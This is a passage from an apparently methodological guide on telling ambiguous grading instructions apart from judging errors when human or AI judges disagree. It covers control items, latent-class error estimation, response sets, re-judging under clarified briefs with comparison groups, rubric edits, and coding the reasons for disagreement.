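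### Whether the error rate carries over

The calculation assumes that judges err as often on real reports as on control items, so the balance of good and bad items matters. In Ghafouri's study, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20B missed 29% of faulty records and flagged 1% of correct ones, while the larger gpt-oss 120B missed 4% and flagged 14%. Suppose a judge of supplier reports misses 20% of bad reports and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. It would be wrong 11% of the time on a control set that is half good and half bad, but only 3.8% of the time on real reports if 90% of them are good. Researchers can give the control set the same balance as the real reports, or estimate the two error rates separately. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten items of each kind and adding more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

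Difficulty is harder to match. With the full record and instructions to check each step, Ghafouri's judges caught an average of 93% of dose errors but only 49% of misreported clinical values. A control set of dose errors would therefore greatly underestimate how often the judges miss misreported values. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three AI judges assessing web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the agents' records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis and warn that length alone may not explain the drop.

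In the supplier example, *d* would be 9% instead of 25% if judges erred on 15% of the real reports. If they erred on 18.4%, mistakes could explain every split. Using an error rate measured on easier control items could therefore make ambiguity look much more common than it is.

Choosing control items by expert agreement can cause this problem. Researchers who keep only the reports on which several experts independently reach the same verdict will tend to keep those that are easy to judge. With a planted error, experts who know where to look can agree on an item even if the error is hard to find. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers largely agreed that wrong doses and thresholds mattered, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well.

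A person could also check a random sample of the real items. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, this kept the maximum bias in agents' estimated success rates below 0.003, compared with 0.245 when they applied one fixed pair of error rates to every agent. For the supplier reports, though, the checker would need to know which reading each judge followed before calling a verdict a mistake.

Judges may also make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies were 91% to 93% accurate on average but made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Shared mistakes cause fewer splits, so a calculation that assumes independence makes *q* too high and *d* too low. Researchers can avoid this assumption by counting splits on the control items directly. If two judges make four mistakes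 in total on 40 items, *q* is 10% when the mistakes fall on four different items and zero when both judges get the same two items wrong. This estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 23% for 4 splits in 40 items.

### Twins of the real reports

Twins made from the real reports match their difficulty most closely. A researcher could take a random sample of the 200 reports, add a recommendation wherever one is missing, and check every figure against the accounts to establish the correct verdict. The twins would have the same firms, figures and prose as the originals, so the same errors would be about as easy to miss. The sample should come from all 200 reports because a judge is more likely to have made a mistake on the 60 disputed ones.

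The check against the accounts matters because an AI-written original may already contain mistakes. Farrow and colleagues did not verify that their original answers were free of errors, so they could still test whether a planted error lowered the score, but they could not treat every original as an item that should pass.

Twins settle only the ambiguities that researchers have noticed. If some judges also interpret "financially sound" more strictly than others, adding a recommendation won't resolve that difference. The stricter verdicts would then count as mistakes, which would raise *e* and lower *d*. The edit could also make a report easier to judge in other ways, for instance by drawing attention to the firm's debt.

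### Estimating errors without known answers

Control items are expensive, and statisticians have a method that doesn't need them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from medical records when the patient's true response is unknown. For the supplier reports, the calculation could start by treating the majority verdict on each report as provisionally correct. It then alternates between two steps:

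1. Estimate each judge's error rates against the provisional answers.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each report should pass, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.

The steps repeat until the figures stop changing.

The method assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, the judges' verdicts are independent. In its simplest version, each judge has a single error rate. If Judges A and B err at rates *a* and *b*, their disagreement rate satisfies

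1 − 2*D* = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*b*)

With two judges, the disagreement rate gives only one equation, which isn't enough to determine two error rates. If the two error rates are equal, a disagreement rate of 30% means each is 18.4%, as in the last row of the earlier table. The model has no term for judges reading an instruction differently, so all 60 disagreements count as mistakes.

Three judges form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for all three error rates. Suppose nobody makes a mistake, 60 of the 200 otherwise sound reports lack a recommendation, and only Judge A requires one. A disagrees with each of the other judges, B and C, on 30% of reports, while B and C never disagree. Solving the equations gives A an error rate of 30% and B and C error rates of zero. If C had also required a recommendation, B would have had the 30% error rate instead, because the result depends on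 which reading is more common among the judges.

Adding item difficulty doesn't solve this. One successor, GLAD, calculates the probability that a judge labels an item correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−*αβ*))

where *α* is the judge's ability and *β* is how easy the item is, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. When *β* is close to zero, even a very able judge is right only about half the time. Reports that divide the judges because of the missing instruction would therefore tend to look very difficult, although each judge may have found them easy.

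Ambiguity can count as error in other measures too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI judges label sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent judges. The Dawid–Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. But Kohli counted any label that differed from the human majority's as an error, even on items where people were closely divided, so some of those errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

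Overlapping errors also violate the assumption of independence. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated accuracy of the tests. Assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, compare a model in which each item has one true label with a model in which the true label can differ from person to person. They test both on the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI* and offer a way to assess which model fits a task better. If the second model fits better, that would be a reason not to treat every minority verdict as a mistake. However, a consistent mistake would also fit the second model, so the fit alone can't establish that a judge's view is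 a reasonable reading.

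## Letting judges mark every verdict they would accept

A judge who fails the packaging firm's report for lacking a recommendation may be certain that the brief requires one, or may think a pass would be just as reasonable. A single verdict can't distinguish these cases, but most evaluations use *forced choice*, where the judge must give only one verdict. The alternative is to ask for the judge's *response set*, every verdict the judge would accept as reasonable for the item. For a supplier report, the judge could mark "pass", "fail" or both.

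Suppose 100 judges assess one report under forced choice, and 60 pass it while 40 fail it. Very different situations could produce that split.

| | Everyone accepts both | Two firm camps | One view, many slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judges would accept after careful thought | 100 accept both | 60 accept only a pass, 40 only a fail | 100 accept only a pass |
| Verdicts under forced choice | 60 pass, 40 fail | 60 pass, 40 fail | 60 pass, 40 fail |
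| Response sets they mark | 100 mark both | 60 mark pass, 40 mark fail | 60 mark pass, 40 mark fail |

The last row assumes that judges make mistakes as often when marking response sets as when giving one verdict. Response sets show when judges would have accepted either verdict and disagreed only because they had to choose one. They don't distinguish two groups with firm, opposing views from one group that makes a lot of mistakes.

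### From a judge's view to a verdict

Guerdan and colleagues describe mathematically how judges' views of an item turn into a split like this one. Suppose the judges have to say whether a report meets the brief, and the possible answers are Yes and No. A judge's response set can then be Yes only, No only or both. The model has four parts:

- **θ\*** is the share of judges with each *stable response set*, meaning the answers they would consistently endorse when doing the task carefully.
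- **E**, the error matrix, gives the probability that a judge with a particular stable response set marks each possible set. A judge might overlook a reasonable answer or endorse one by mistake.
- **F**, the forced-choice matrix, gives the probability that a judge who would mark a particular set picks each answer when only one is allowed.
- **O** is the resulting split between Yes and No.

The parts fit together as

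O = F(Eθ\*)

In the next table, half the judges would accept only Yes, a quarter only No, and a quarter both. Each of the first three rows shows how often judges with one of these stable response sets mark each answer, and these frequencies form one column of E.

| Stable response set | Share of judges (θ\*) | Marks Yes only | Marks No only | Marks both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
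| No only | 25% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Both | 25% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| All judges (Eθ\*) | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The share marking Yes only is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 50%. The same method gives the other two totals.

Under forced choice, the 50% of judges who would mark only Yes choose Yes, and the 30% who would mark only No choose No. If the 20% who would mark both choose Yes half the time, 60% of the answers are Yes (50% + 0.5 × 20%) and 40% are No. But half the judges would accept No (30% + 20%), so forced choice understates how many are willing to fail the report.

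Working backwards from the 60/40 split is much harder. Even if no judge made mistakes and researchers knew that judges who accept both answers choose Yes half the time, the share who accept both could be anything from zero to 80%. The same split would result if 60% accepted only Yes and 40% only No, or if 20% accepted only Yes and 80% accepted both.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, when raters make no errors, forced choice reveals θ\* only if the task is *fully specified*, which means that every possible response set has its own answer. Here, raters would need a third option, such as "either is defensible", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In their simulations, one human rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing an AI judge as three without the extra option.

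### If judges differ in carelessness or in how they break ties

The model makes two independence assumptions. *Error independence* means that judges with the same stable response set for an item have the same probability of making each kind of error. *Forced-choice independence* means that judges who mark the same response set have the same probability of choosing each answer from it, even if they would have accepted different answers on careful thought.

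For a fixed group of judges and a single item, the equation holds without these assumptions if E and F contain the group's average rates. Problems arise when researchers apply those averages to particular judges or to another group.

Suppose half the judges slip 2% of the time and the other half slip 18% of the time, for an average of 10%. Only judges from the careless half see a certain report, and all of them would accept only Yes if they thought carefully. They mark No 18% of the time. Correcting with the average rate gives (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10%, which makes it look as if 10% of these judges hold a stricter view when none of them do.

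Different habits for breaking ties can be just as misleading. Suppose Judges A and B make no mistakes, and all 60 of their disagreements on the supplier reports occur where both would accept either verdict. If each judge chose at random, they would agree on about half of the reports where either verdict was acceptable, so there would be about 120 such reports. But if A always failed these reports and B always passed them, there would be only 60. The judges would also seem to disagree firmly, although each would accept the other's verdict.

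In the simulations, each AI judge has its own way of breaking ties but never makes errors. Assuming no errors is generous, because AI judges' verdicts can vary a lot between runs. Some of that variation may not be error, though, since a judge that accepts both verdicts could alternate between them.

### Choosing an AI judge

Requiring a single verdict can make the wrong AI judge look best. Suppose people accept either "pass" or "fail" for reports without a recommendation, but usually choose "pass" when they have to pick one. One AI judge also accepts both verdicts but usually picks "fail". Another accepts only "pass". The second judge matches people's choices more often, even though the first accepts the same verdicts as they do.

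In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters on 11 real-world rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets, which include every verdict a rater would accept. In an example from the guide to their code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth by forced choice.

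The preferred measure compares the share of people who include each answer in their response sets with the corresponding share for the AI judge, squares the difference and averages over the items. An AI judge scores well if it accepts the same answers as people do, even if it chooses differently among them when it must pick only one.

The first version of the paper reported a loss of 34%, from a single task in which five LLMs rated the toxicity of online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. People had rated the comments under forced choice, and the available data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. Nobody knew how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several possible rates. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the people would include "toxic" in their response sets, and measured how often each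 LLM judge led to the same decision.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Ordinary agreement with the majority verdict selected Claude at every rate. At 30%, that choice scored 0.55 when 0.84 was available, which is the 34% shortfall. At 20% or below, Claude was the better choice.

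The size of the loss therefore depends on an assumption about people's unrecorded views. To check whether 30% was plausible, the first version measured the same rate in the AI judges' answers. It was 32% for Claude and 44% for Mistral Small, but between 4% and 11% for the other three models. These rates are weak evidence about the people who rated the comments. The published code has a setting for the same kind of reconstruction, so results for any dataset without real response sets still depend on the rate that researchers choose. On the toxicity task, raising the assumed rate from zero to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

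The comparison also depends on what the evaluation is for. Both the preferred measure and the definition of a toxic comment use response sets. If a company instead wants to follow the majority's forced-choice verdict, ordinary agreement may be a sensible way to choose a judge. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes the related point that labelling schemes that allow only one label per item need an explicit rule for breaking ties, and that people have to set the rule's priorities because the data cannot supply them.

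### What a judge's marks can miss

Judges can mark a verdict as reasonable only if they think of a reason for it. A judge who has never wondered whether a recommendation is compulsory will mark only "pass" for the packaging firm's report, even if they would accept a fail once a colleague explained why. If every judge misses the same reading, their response sets will match and the brief will look clear.

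Showing judges the possible readings could help them notice more of the verdicts they would accept. *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of labelling how passages of text relate, such as cause or contrast. Workers used a wider range of labels when they saw all the options than when they had to describe the relation more freely. After the researchers combined the workers' answers, half of the relation types at the level studied never appeared under the freer method. Workers who noticed more types under one method also tended to notice more under the other, so some people were better at seeing alternatives.

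But agreement was lower when workers saw the full list. A list may remind judges of readings they had overlooked, or lead them to endorse readings they would otherwise have considered far-fetched. For pass-or-fail work, displaying both verdicts wouldn't be enough, because that leaves out the reading that would justify each one.

Judges may also mark both verdicts to save effort. Judge B could do this for the haulage firm's report instead of checking its debt against the accounts. The guide to the code suggests that response sets may reduce the work on simple yes-or-no tasks, because judges don't have to agonise over a forced choice, but that judging may take longer when there are many options. It says this needs more research.

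An honest judge can still confuse their own uncertainty with ambiguity in the task. If Judge B can't find the accounts, both verdicts may seem reasonable, although the accounts would settle the matter. Judges could mark a separate "I can't tell" option, or answer a follow-up question about whether more information would settle the verdict. Recording this uncertainty separately avoids a problem in Civil Comments, where one category combined people who thought a comment wasn't toxic with people who couldn't decide.

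Even when a judge is right to mark both verdicts, the mark doesn't show what needs fixing. On a supplier report, for example, the judge might want a rule about recommendations or a definition of "financially sound".

### Estimating the rates in the model

Researchers can learn about F by asking the same judges for both a forced choice and a response set. In the worked example, 60% of judges choose Yes, including 10% of all judges who would mark both answers, so one in six Yes answers comes from a judge who would also accept No. According to the guide, about 100 pairs of forced choices and response sets are enough to reconstruct response sets for a larger forced-choice dataset with reasonable accuracy. But the one-in-six rate depends partly on how many judges accept both answers, so it may not hold for a batch of clearer reports.

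These pairs don't reveal E, because a judge may make the same mistake under both formats. Whether that matters depends on what the ratings are used for. In the simulations, even a 30% error rate in the human ratings usually affected which AI judge looked best less than forced choice did, partly because every AI judge was compared with the same faulty ratings. But the errors substantially distorted estimates of how common a property was among the outputs, and they would also distort an estimate of how many splits come from ambiguity.

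Control items can supply part of E. They show how often judges mark the wrong verdict and how often they hedge by marking both. But they can't show how often a judge who would accept both verdicts overlooks one, because a control item never has two acceptable verdicts.

To estimate that rate, researchers need to know what the same judge would accept with more time and care, for instance by asking them to mark the report again. Repeated marking also helps to separate firm camps from slips. If every judge accepts only a pass but slips 40% of the time, and the slips are independent, 48% will change their mark on the second attempt, while members of two firm camps will keep theirs. This comparison is less reliable if judges remember their first mark, because they may just repeat it. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, warns that when repeated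 choices are not independent, the proportions choosing each option can lead to the wrong conclusion.

A judge's settled view can also be wrong, such as the belief that leases are not debts when the brief makes clear that they are. In the model, that belief is still part of θ\*, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as genuine differences in interpretation. A control item about leases would expose the mistake, but repeated marking would not. Even an accurate estimate of θ\* would therefore combine reasonable readings with stable errors.

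## Judging again after clarifying the instructions

Researchers can test more directly which part of the instructions needs fixing by changing the instructions. Asking judges to mark every verdict they would accept doesn't show this. After collecting a first round of verdicts, researchers find an ambiguity that seems to be dividing the judges, write a sentence that settles it, and ask for a second round. If disagreement falls by more than it would have under the old wording, the new sentence probably made the difference. The comparison matters because people often agree more the second time even when the instructions stay the same.

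### Finding an ambiguity to settle

If many of the 60 disputed supplier reports lack a recommendation, the missing rule is a likely cause of the disagreement, and the person who wrote the brief can decide what the rule should be.

Han and Kim automated this search for use with AI judges. They divided each rubric into clauses, had five judges apply every clause to a sample of outputs, and counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. An editor model then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using the outputs the judges had disagreed on and the reasons they had given.

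This method can't find an ambiguity that all the judges read the same way. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, instead asked online workers to look for borderline cases before any labelling began. For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", one worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua with the description "toy dog". The researchers had thought a toy dog was a children's toy and learned that the term also covers small breeds. When workers could see earlier submissions, 93% of their examples were valid, compared with 60% when they searched alone, though each figure comes from only 15 examples.

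### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends having the same experts label material again after the guidelines are revised, and using their agreement to decide whether the revision worked. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly recommends refining an AI judge's prompt, running it again and recalculating agreement. This is a practical way to improve instructions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new wording.

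People catch some of their own mistakes on a second look. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people to rate how positive film reviews were, answer multiple-choice maths questions and solve problems about the timing of events. They then showed people an earlier answer to each item and let them revise it, without clarifying the task. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.819 to 0.892 on the reviews, from 0.685 to 0.731 on the maths and from 0.529 to 0.560 on the timing problems. Average accuracy on the maths questions also rose, from 83% to 88%, so part of the new agreement came from corrected mistakes. Some may also have come from imitation, because the earlier answer was sometimes another person's.

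A before-and-after comparison is even less reliable if the judges return only to the items they disagreed on. Suppose Judges A and B judge only the 60 disputed reports again, under the same brief. Assume that each errs 5% of the time, as in the control-item calculation, and that their mistakes in the two rounds are independent. About 46 of the original splits were on reports where the judges' readings conflicted, and 14 came from mistakes alone. About 13 of the 14 would disappear, because the judges would rarely make a mistake on the same report in both rounds, and so would about 4 of the 46. That leaves 43 splits, a fall of more than a quarter with no change to the brief. If the judges also judged the other 140 reports again, they would split on about 17 of them, so the disagreement rate across all 200 would still be 30%.

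This drift is stronger when judges are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Han and Kim guarded against drift by using a fifth of their material to choose the disputed clauses and measuring agreement on the rest.

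### Adding a group with unchanged wording

Judging all the reports again prevents the drift, but not the effect of a second look. To measure that effect, judges have to assess some of the reports in the second round without the clarification.

Suppose researchers divide the 200 supplier reports at random into two groups of 100, with 30 disputed reports in each. The judges then judge one group again using the original brief, and the other using the same brief with an added sentence saying that a report doesn't need to end with a recommendation.

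| | Original brief again | Clarified brief |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in the first round | 30% | 30% |
| Disagreement in the second round | 26% | 14% |
| Fall | 4 points | 16 points |

Disagreement also fell by 4 points under the original brief, so the estimated effect of the clarification is 26 − 14, or 12 points. Without the comparison group, the estimate would have been the full 16 points.

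The standard error of that difference is

√(0.26 × 0.74/100 + 0.14 × 0.86/100) = 0.056

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 12 points, from about 1 to 23. The clarification probably helped, but it may have removed anywhere from almost none to most of the disagreement. Halving the interval would take about 400 reports in each group.

Based on the control items, settling every conflict between readings should cut disagreement from 30% to 9.5%, or about 20 points. That figure is also inside the interval, so the two methods are consistent. The lower estimate of 12 points from judging again could be due to chance, or the new sentence may have settled only some of the conflicts.

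Judges may also take more care just because they have received new instructions. Researchers can control for this by giving the comparison group *placebo wording*, an added sentence that doesn't clarify any disputed point, such as a note that all the reports are in English. A reminder to read each report carefully would be a poor placebo because it could prevent mistakes.

Pradhan and colleagues had different workers label images with no examples, with randomly chosen examples, or with guidance on ambiguous cases. The random examples served as something close to a placebo. When only real dogs counted, accuracy was 75.6% with no examples, 83.0% with random ones and 91.0% with short descriptions of ambiguous cases and their correct labels. Random examples therefore produced nearly half of the 15.4-point gain. When wolves and foxes counted too, random examples lowered accuracy from 70.1% to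 66.4%, while the descriptions again raised it to 91.0%. The experiment measured how well workers followed the intended reading, not how often they disagreed, but it shows that extra material can change verdicts even when researchers haven't chosen it to resolve an ambiguity.

### The same judges or new ones

If the same judges return for the second round, researchers can see whose verdicts changed. Under the added sentence, Judge A should pass the packaging firm's report, while Judge B's verdict should stay the same. But judges may remember their first verdicts and repeat them, or keep reading the instructions the old way out of habit. They also can't forget a clarification, so they have to judge the reports assigned to the original wording before they see the new wording. Practice or tiredness could then affect their verdicts on the two groups of reports differently.

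Researchers can assign new judges at random to the original or the clarified instructions and compare the disagreement rates. This makes the first round unnecessary. New judges have no earlier verdicts to remember, and they judge the outputs only once, so a second look can't affect the results either.

One pair of judges may be more careful than another, or its two judges may happen to interpret the brief the same way. If both judges with the original brief thought that recommendations were optional, they wouldn't disagree about the packaging firm's report, and the clarification would seem useless. A study with new judges therefore needs several pairs for each brief. The interval of 1 to 23 points doesn't account for differences between pairs, because it assumes that the choice of reports is the only source of random variation.

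AI judges make the comparison easier because the same model can judge every report under both briefs in separate runs, with no memory of the other run. The judges and reports therefore stay the same in both conditions. Researchers should keep a model's earlier verdict out of its prompt. In Tao and colleagues' study, people's answers improved on average when they revised them, but none of the five main models improved consistently. On the film reviews, revision made every model less accurate, raising the squared error by 5% to 29%. Part of this increase came from a prompt that asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, and a neutral prompt made the increase smaller.

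### What else a clarification can change

Even a precise estimate of 12 points wouldn't prove that the missing rule had caused 12 splits in every 100 reports, because a clearer brief can also prevent mistakes. For instance, if the new sentence told judges to pass a report without a recommendation "as long as its debt figures match the accounts", Judge B would probably catch the wrong debt in the haulage firm's report.

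One check is whether disagreement decreased only on the reports that the clarification affects. Suppose 40 of the 100 reports in each group lack a recommendation, and the judges split on 20 of those under the original brief and on 8 under the clarified one. If they split on 6 of the other 60 under both briefs, the whole drop is among the reports where the missing rule matters. If disagreement also decreased among the other 60, or on control items, the added sentence was probably helping judges avoid mistakes.

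It can be hard to tell whether a rewrite has fixed an ambiguous instruction or a judging mistake. Han and Kim describe a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Two AI judges passed a test answer made up entirely of follow-up questions. One correctly explained that the answer failed, then recorded the criterion as met. Han and Kim treat this as an ambiguity in how a negative criterion translates into a verdict. But the criterion stated which value to record if an answer failed, so the verdict looks at least as much like a mistake. Rewriting the criterion in positive terms might fix the problem whether it came from ambiguity or a mistake.

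A clarification can also miss the ambiguity that causes the disagreement. A rule about recommendations won't help judges who differ over how strictly to read "financially sound", and researchers who saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the judges were careless. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) has a related problem. Its guidelines were piloted on about 50 samples and revised, and the paper attributes the remaining disagreement to difficult boundary cases rather than unclear guidelines. Part of its evidence is that all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items. But an instruction with two readings would usually split five people into two groups, so complete disagreement would be rare even if the guidelines were still ambiguous.

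A clarification can settle cases that it doesn't mention. In Pradhan and colleagues' experiment, workers who learned that robot dogs didn't count also tended to exclude stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys was 22% with random examples and 89% to 100% with clarifying examples.

The most serious problem is a clarification that narrows the task. If the brief told judges to pass every report whose figures match the accounts, disagreement would fall sharply because they would stop arguing about recommendations and what counts as sound. But their verdicts would no longer show whether a report had assessed the supplier properly. Psychiatrists who revise diagnostic criteria face the same risk, as do developers who refine the rules in an AI constitution, the written principles a model should follow.

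Agreement figures won't show whether a new brief still measures the right thing, because judges can agree on the wrong reading. When workers were given random examples, and wolves and foxes counted as dogs, they were right on 98.6% of clear images but only 41.7% of ambiguous ones, where the majority of nine workers was wrong. If only some of the workers had then taken in a clarification, the verdicts overall would have become more accurate, but disagreement would have risen. To check a new brief, researchers can ask the person who commissioned the reports to judge a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts.

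### Choosing a different remedy for each item

A clarification to the brief applies to every item, even those that were never in doubt. Chen and Zhang designed a procedure called Judgment Sieve that chooses a remedy for each item separately. Raters mark the range of ratings they would accept, much like a response set on a continuous scale. The procedure calculates two scores from these ranges:

- *Ambiguity* is the average width of the ranges.
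- *Disagreement* is how much less the ranges overlap than ranges of the same widths would if they were placed at random.

Suppose two judges rate a supplier report on a scale from 0 to 1. One accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 and the other anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges, which is 0.3. The ranges overlap by 0.1, which is half of the first range and a quarter of the second. The procedure takes the overlap expected by chance to be the width of the other judge's range, which is 0.4 for the first judge and 0.2 for the second. The actual overlap is higher by 0.1 and 0.05, an average of 0.075, so the disagreement score is −0.075. A positive score would mean that the judges' ranges overlapped less than expected by chance.

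"Ambiguity" here means that individual raters are unsure about an item, which is different from specification ambiguity. If some judges were certain that a recommendation was compulsory and others were certain that it was optional, they would mark narrow ranges far apart, and their conflict would show up in the disagreement score.

Items with high ambiguity scores get more context. For items with high disagreement scores, a small group discusses the case and adds a general guideline to the instructions. Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on word pairs and online comments, using new raters in each condition. Each remedy lowered the matching score by 11% to 26% on the tenth of items where that score was highest.

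Each tenth contained only five items, with about five ratings per item. Chen and Zhang picked those items for their high first-round scores and didn't repeat that round with new raters, so some of the fall may be drift. Each remedy serves as a rough control for the other. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed ones. If drift explained the whole fall, both remedies should have appeared to work on both sets, although with five items per set a real fall could easily go undetected.

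The slight rise in disagreement when every item had context was not statistically significant by the study's threshold on either task, so it is weak evidence of harm. Still, added information can make an item more ambiguous, as happened with the pair "bank" and "money" when the example sentence for "bank" was about a river. Chen and Zhang consider that result desirable because the raters had overlooked a real second meaning.

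Giving everyone the new guidelines had no significant effect on either average. Some guidelines were too narrow to settle many cases, such as a rule that antonyms count as similar. Others were vague, such as one that condescending comments are likely to be toxic. Chen and Zhang also simulated adding context or guidelines only for the highest-scoring items. Both averages fell on both tasks, but not significantly, partly because at least 80% of the items kept their original ratings.

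### Which rubric edits raise agreement

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) edited the rubrics that two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, used to score student essays and to rate how well AI answers followed instructions. They measured the judges' agreement with human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

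Adding context, providing scored examples, and judging each criterion in a separate request tended to help. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau was 0.439 when it judged all the criteria at once and 0.554 with all three changes. On the same essays, Llama did better with separate requests alone (0.547) than with all three changes (0.507).

Dividing a rubric into parts was less reliable. When GPT-4o checked all the parts of an instruction in one request, its tau was 0.167. Checking each part in a separate request raised tau to 0.464, but a single overall rating reached 0.536. This may be because the combined score was the share of parts that an answer satisfied, which weights all parts equally even though some matter more than others.

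The human scores came from existing datasets, and only the AI judges saw the edited rubrics. Huynh and colleagues' results therefore show how to bring AI verdicts closer to people's, but not whether the original rubrics were ambiguous. Examples may help a judge use the scale as people do, or avoid mistakes, even when the criteria are already clear.

Han and Kim designed their study to separate the effect of editing a rubric from the effect of choosing the right clauses to edit. An editor model rewrote either the 23 disputed clauses or, as a control, 23 clauses picked at random from the others, with the same instructions and the same rule for attaching examples. On the SummEval news summaries, alpha with the targeted edits was 0.069 higher than with the original rubric and 0.074 higher than with the control, so editing alone explains little of the gain.

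However, the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. The change in tau was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. The editor wasn't given the expert ratings, so it had no information about which reading the experts had followed. Agreement with people was slightly higher after the random edits than after the targeted ones on all three datasets, although chance could explain each difference.

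The targeted edits had no clear effect on the other two datasets. On HealthBench, alpha fell by 0.012. The edits covered only 5 of the 34 criteria and 15% of the test cases, so even a substantial improvement on those cases would have been hard to see in the overall result. On USR, a set of chatbot replies, alpha rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 minimum Han and Kim had set for counting a rise. Judges already agreed well on several of the qualities they were rating, which left less room for improvement.

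The gain on SummEval may also depend on the choice of models. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, and models from the same family may interpret an edit similarly. After the edits, the two judges from other companies changed their scores less often across repeated runs, but the two larger Claude models changed theirs more often.

Han and Kim conclude that disagreement can show which clauses are ambiguous, but that settling what those clauses mean requires either some human labels or the instructions the original annotators followed.

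## Asking judges to explain and review their verdicts

If Judge A fails the packaging firm's report and writes "no recommendation" beside the verdict, researchers can learn why without writing a new brief or running a second round. They can ask judges for their reasons, have them review those reasons later, and sort the disagreements by cause, as Ward and colleagues did with psychiatrists in 1962. This can supply a cause for every disagreement, but it relies on judges knowing why they gave a verdict and being willing to admit a mistake.

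### From a verdict to a coded reason

For the supplier reports, the procedure could have five steps:

1. Each judge gives a verdict and immediately writes a sentence or two explaining it, naming the part of the report and the line of the brief that decided it.
2. A few weeks later, the judge rereads the report and their own explanation, and says whether the verdict still stands.
3. The judge then reads the other judge's explanation, with the name removed, and answers again.
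4. An interviewer asks both judges about any split that remains, or the judges discuss it.
5. Two coders, who took no part in the judging, independently assign a cause to each split.

The coders need codes that separate causes with different remedies.

| Code | Example | Is a verdict wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings | A thinks the brief requires a recommendation and B thinks it doesn't | No |
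| Missed evidence | B skims past the wrong debt figure | Yes |
| False belief | B thinks leases never count as debts | Yes |
| Missing information | A has the latest accounts and B has only the report | Not if B reasoned well from the report |
| Different values | Both see that reserves are thin, but A tolerates less risk | Only if the brief sets a threshold |
| Slip | B means to click "fail" and clicks "pass" | Yes, but it says little about B's ability |

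A split can have two causes, so coders should be able to use more than one code. They also need an "unclear" option. Judge B will probably withdraw the verdict on the haulage firm after seeing the accounts, but will keep defending the false belief about leases. Coders therefore have to check a judge's defence against the brief.

The list also needs codes for mistakes even when the judges are experts. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human rights lawyers to highlight the facts in 40 court cases that would affect the outcome. The lawyers' highlighting overlapped only weakly (average kappa 0.24). Xu and colleagues combined earlier lists of causes of disagreement into one that separates problems in the material, such as ambiguous text and missing context, from carelessness and subjectivity in the annotator. They concluded that the disagreements came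 mainly from underspecified legal context. For example, the lawyers wanted to know which allegations were the main ones. But Xu and colleagues didn't measure careless mistakes, which they expected to be rare because they had worked closely with the lawyers. The lawyers also helped develop the categories used to explain their own disagreements.

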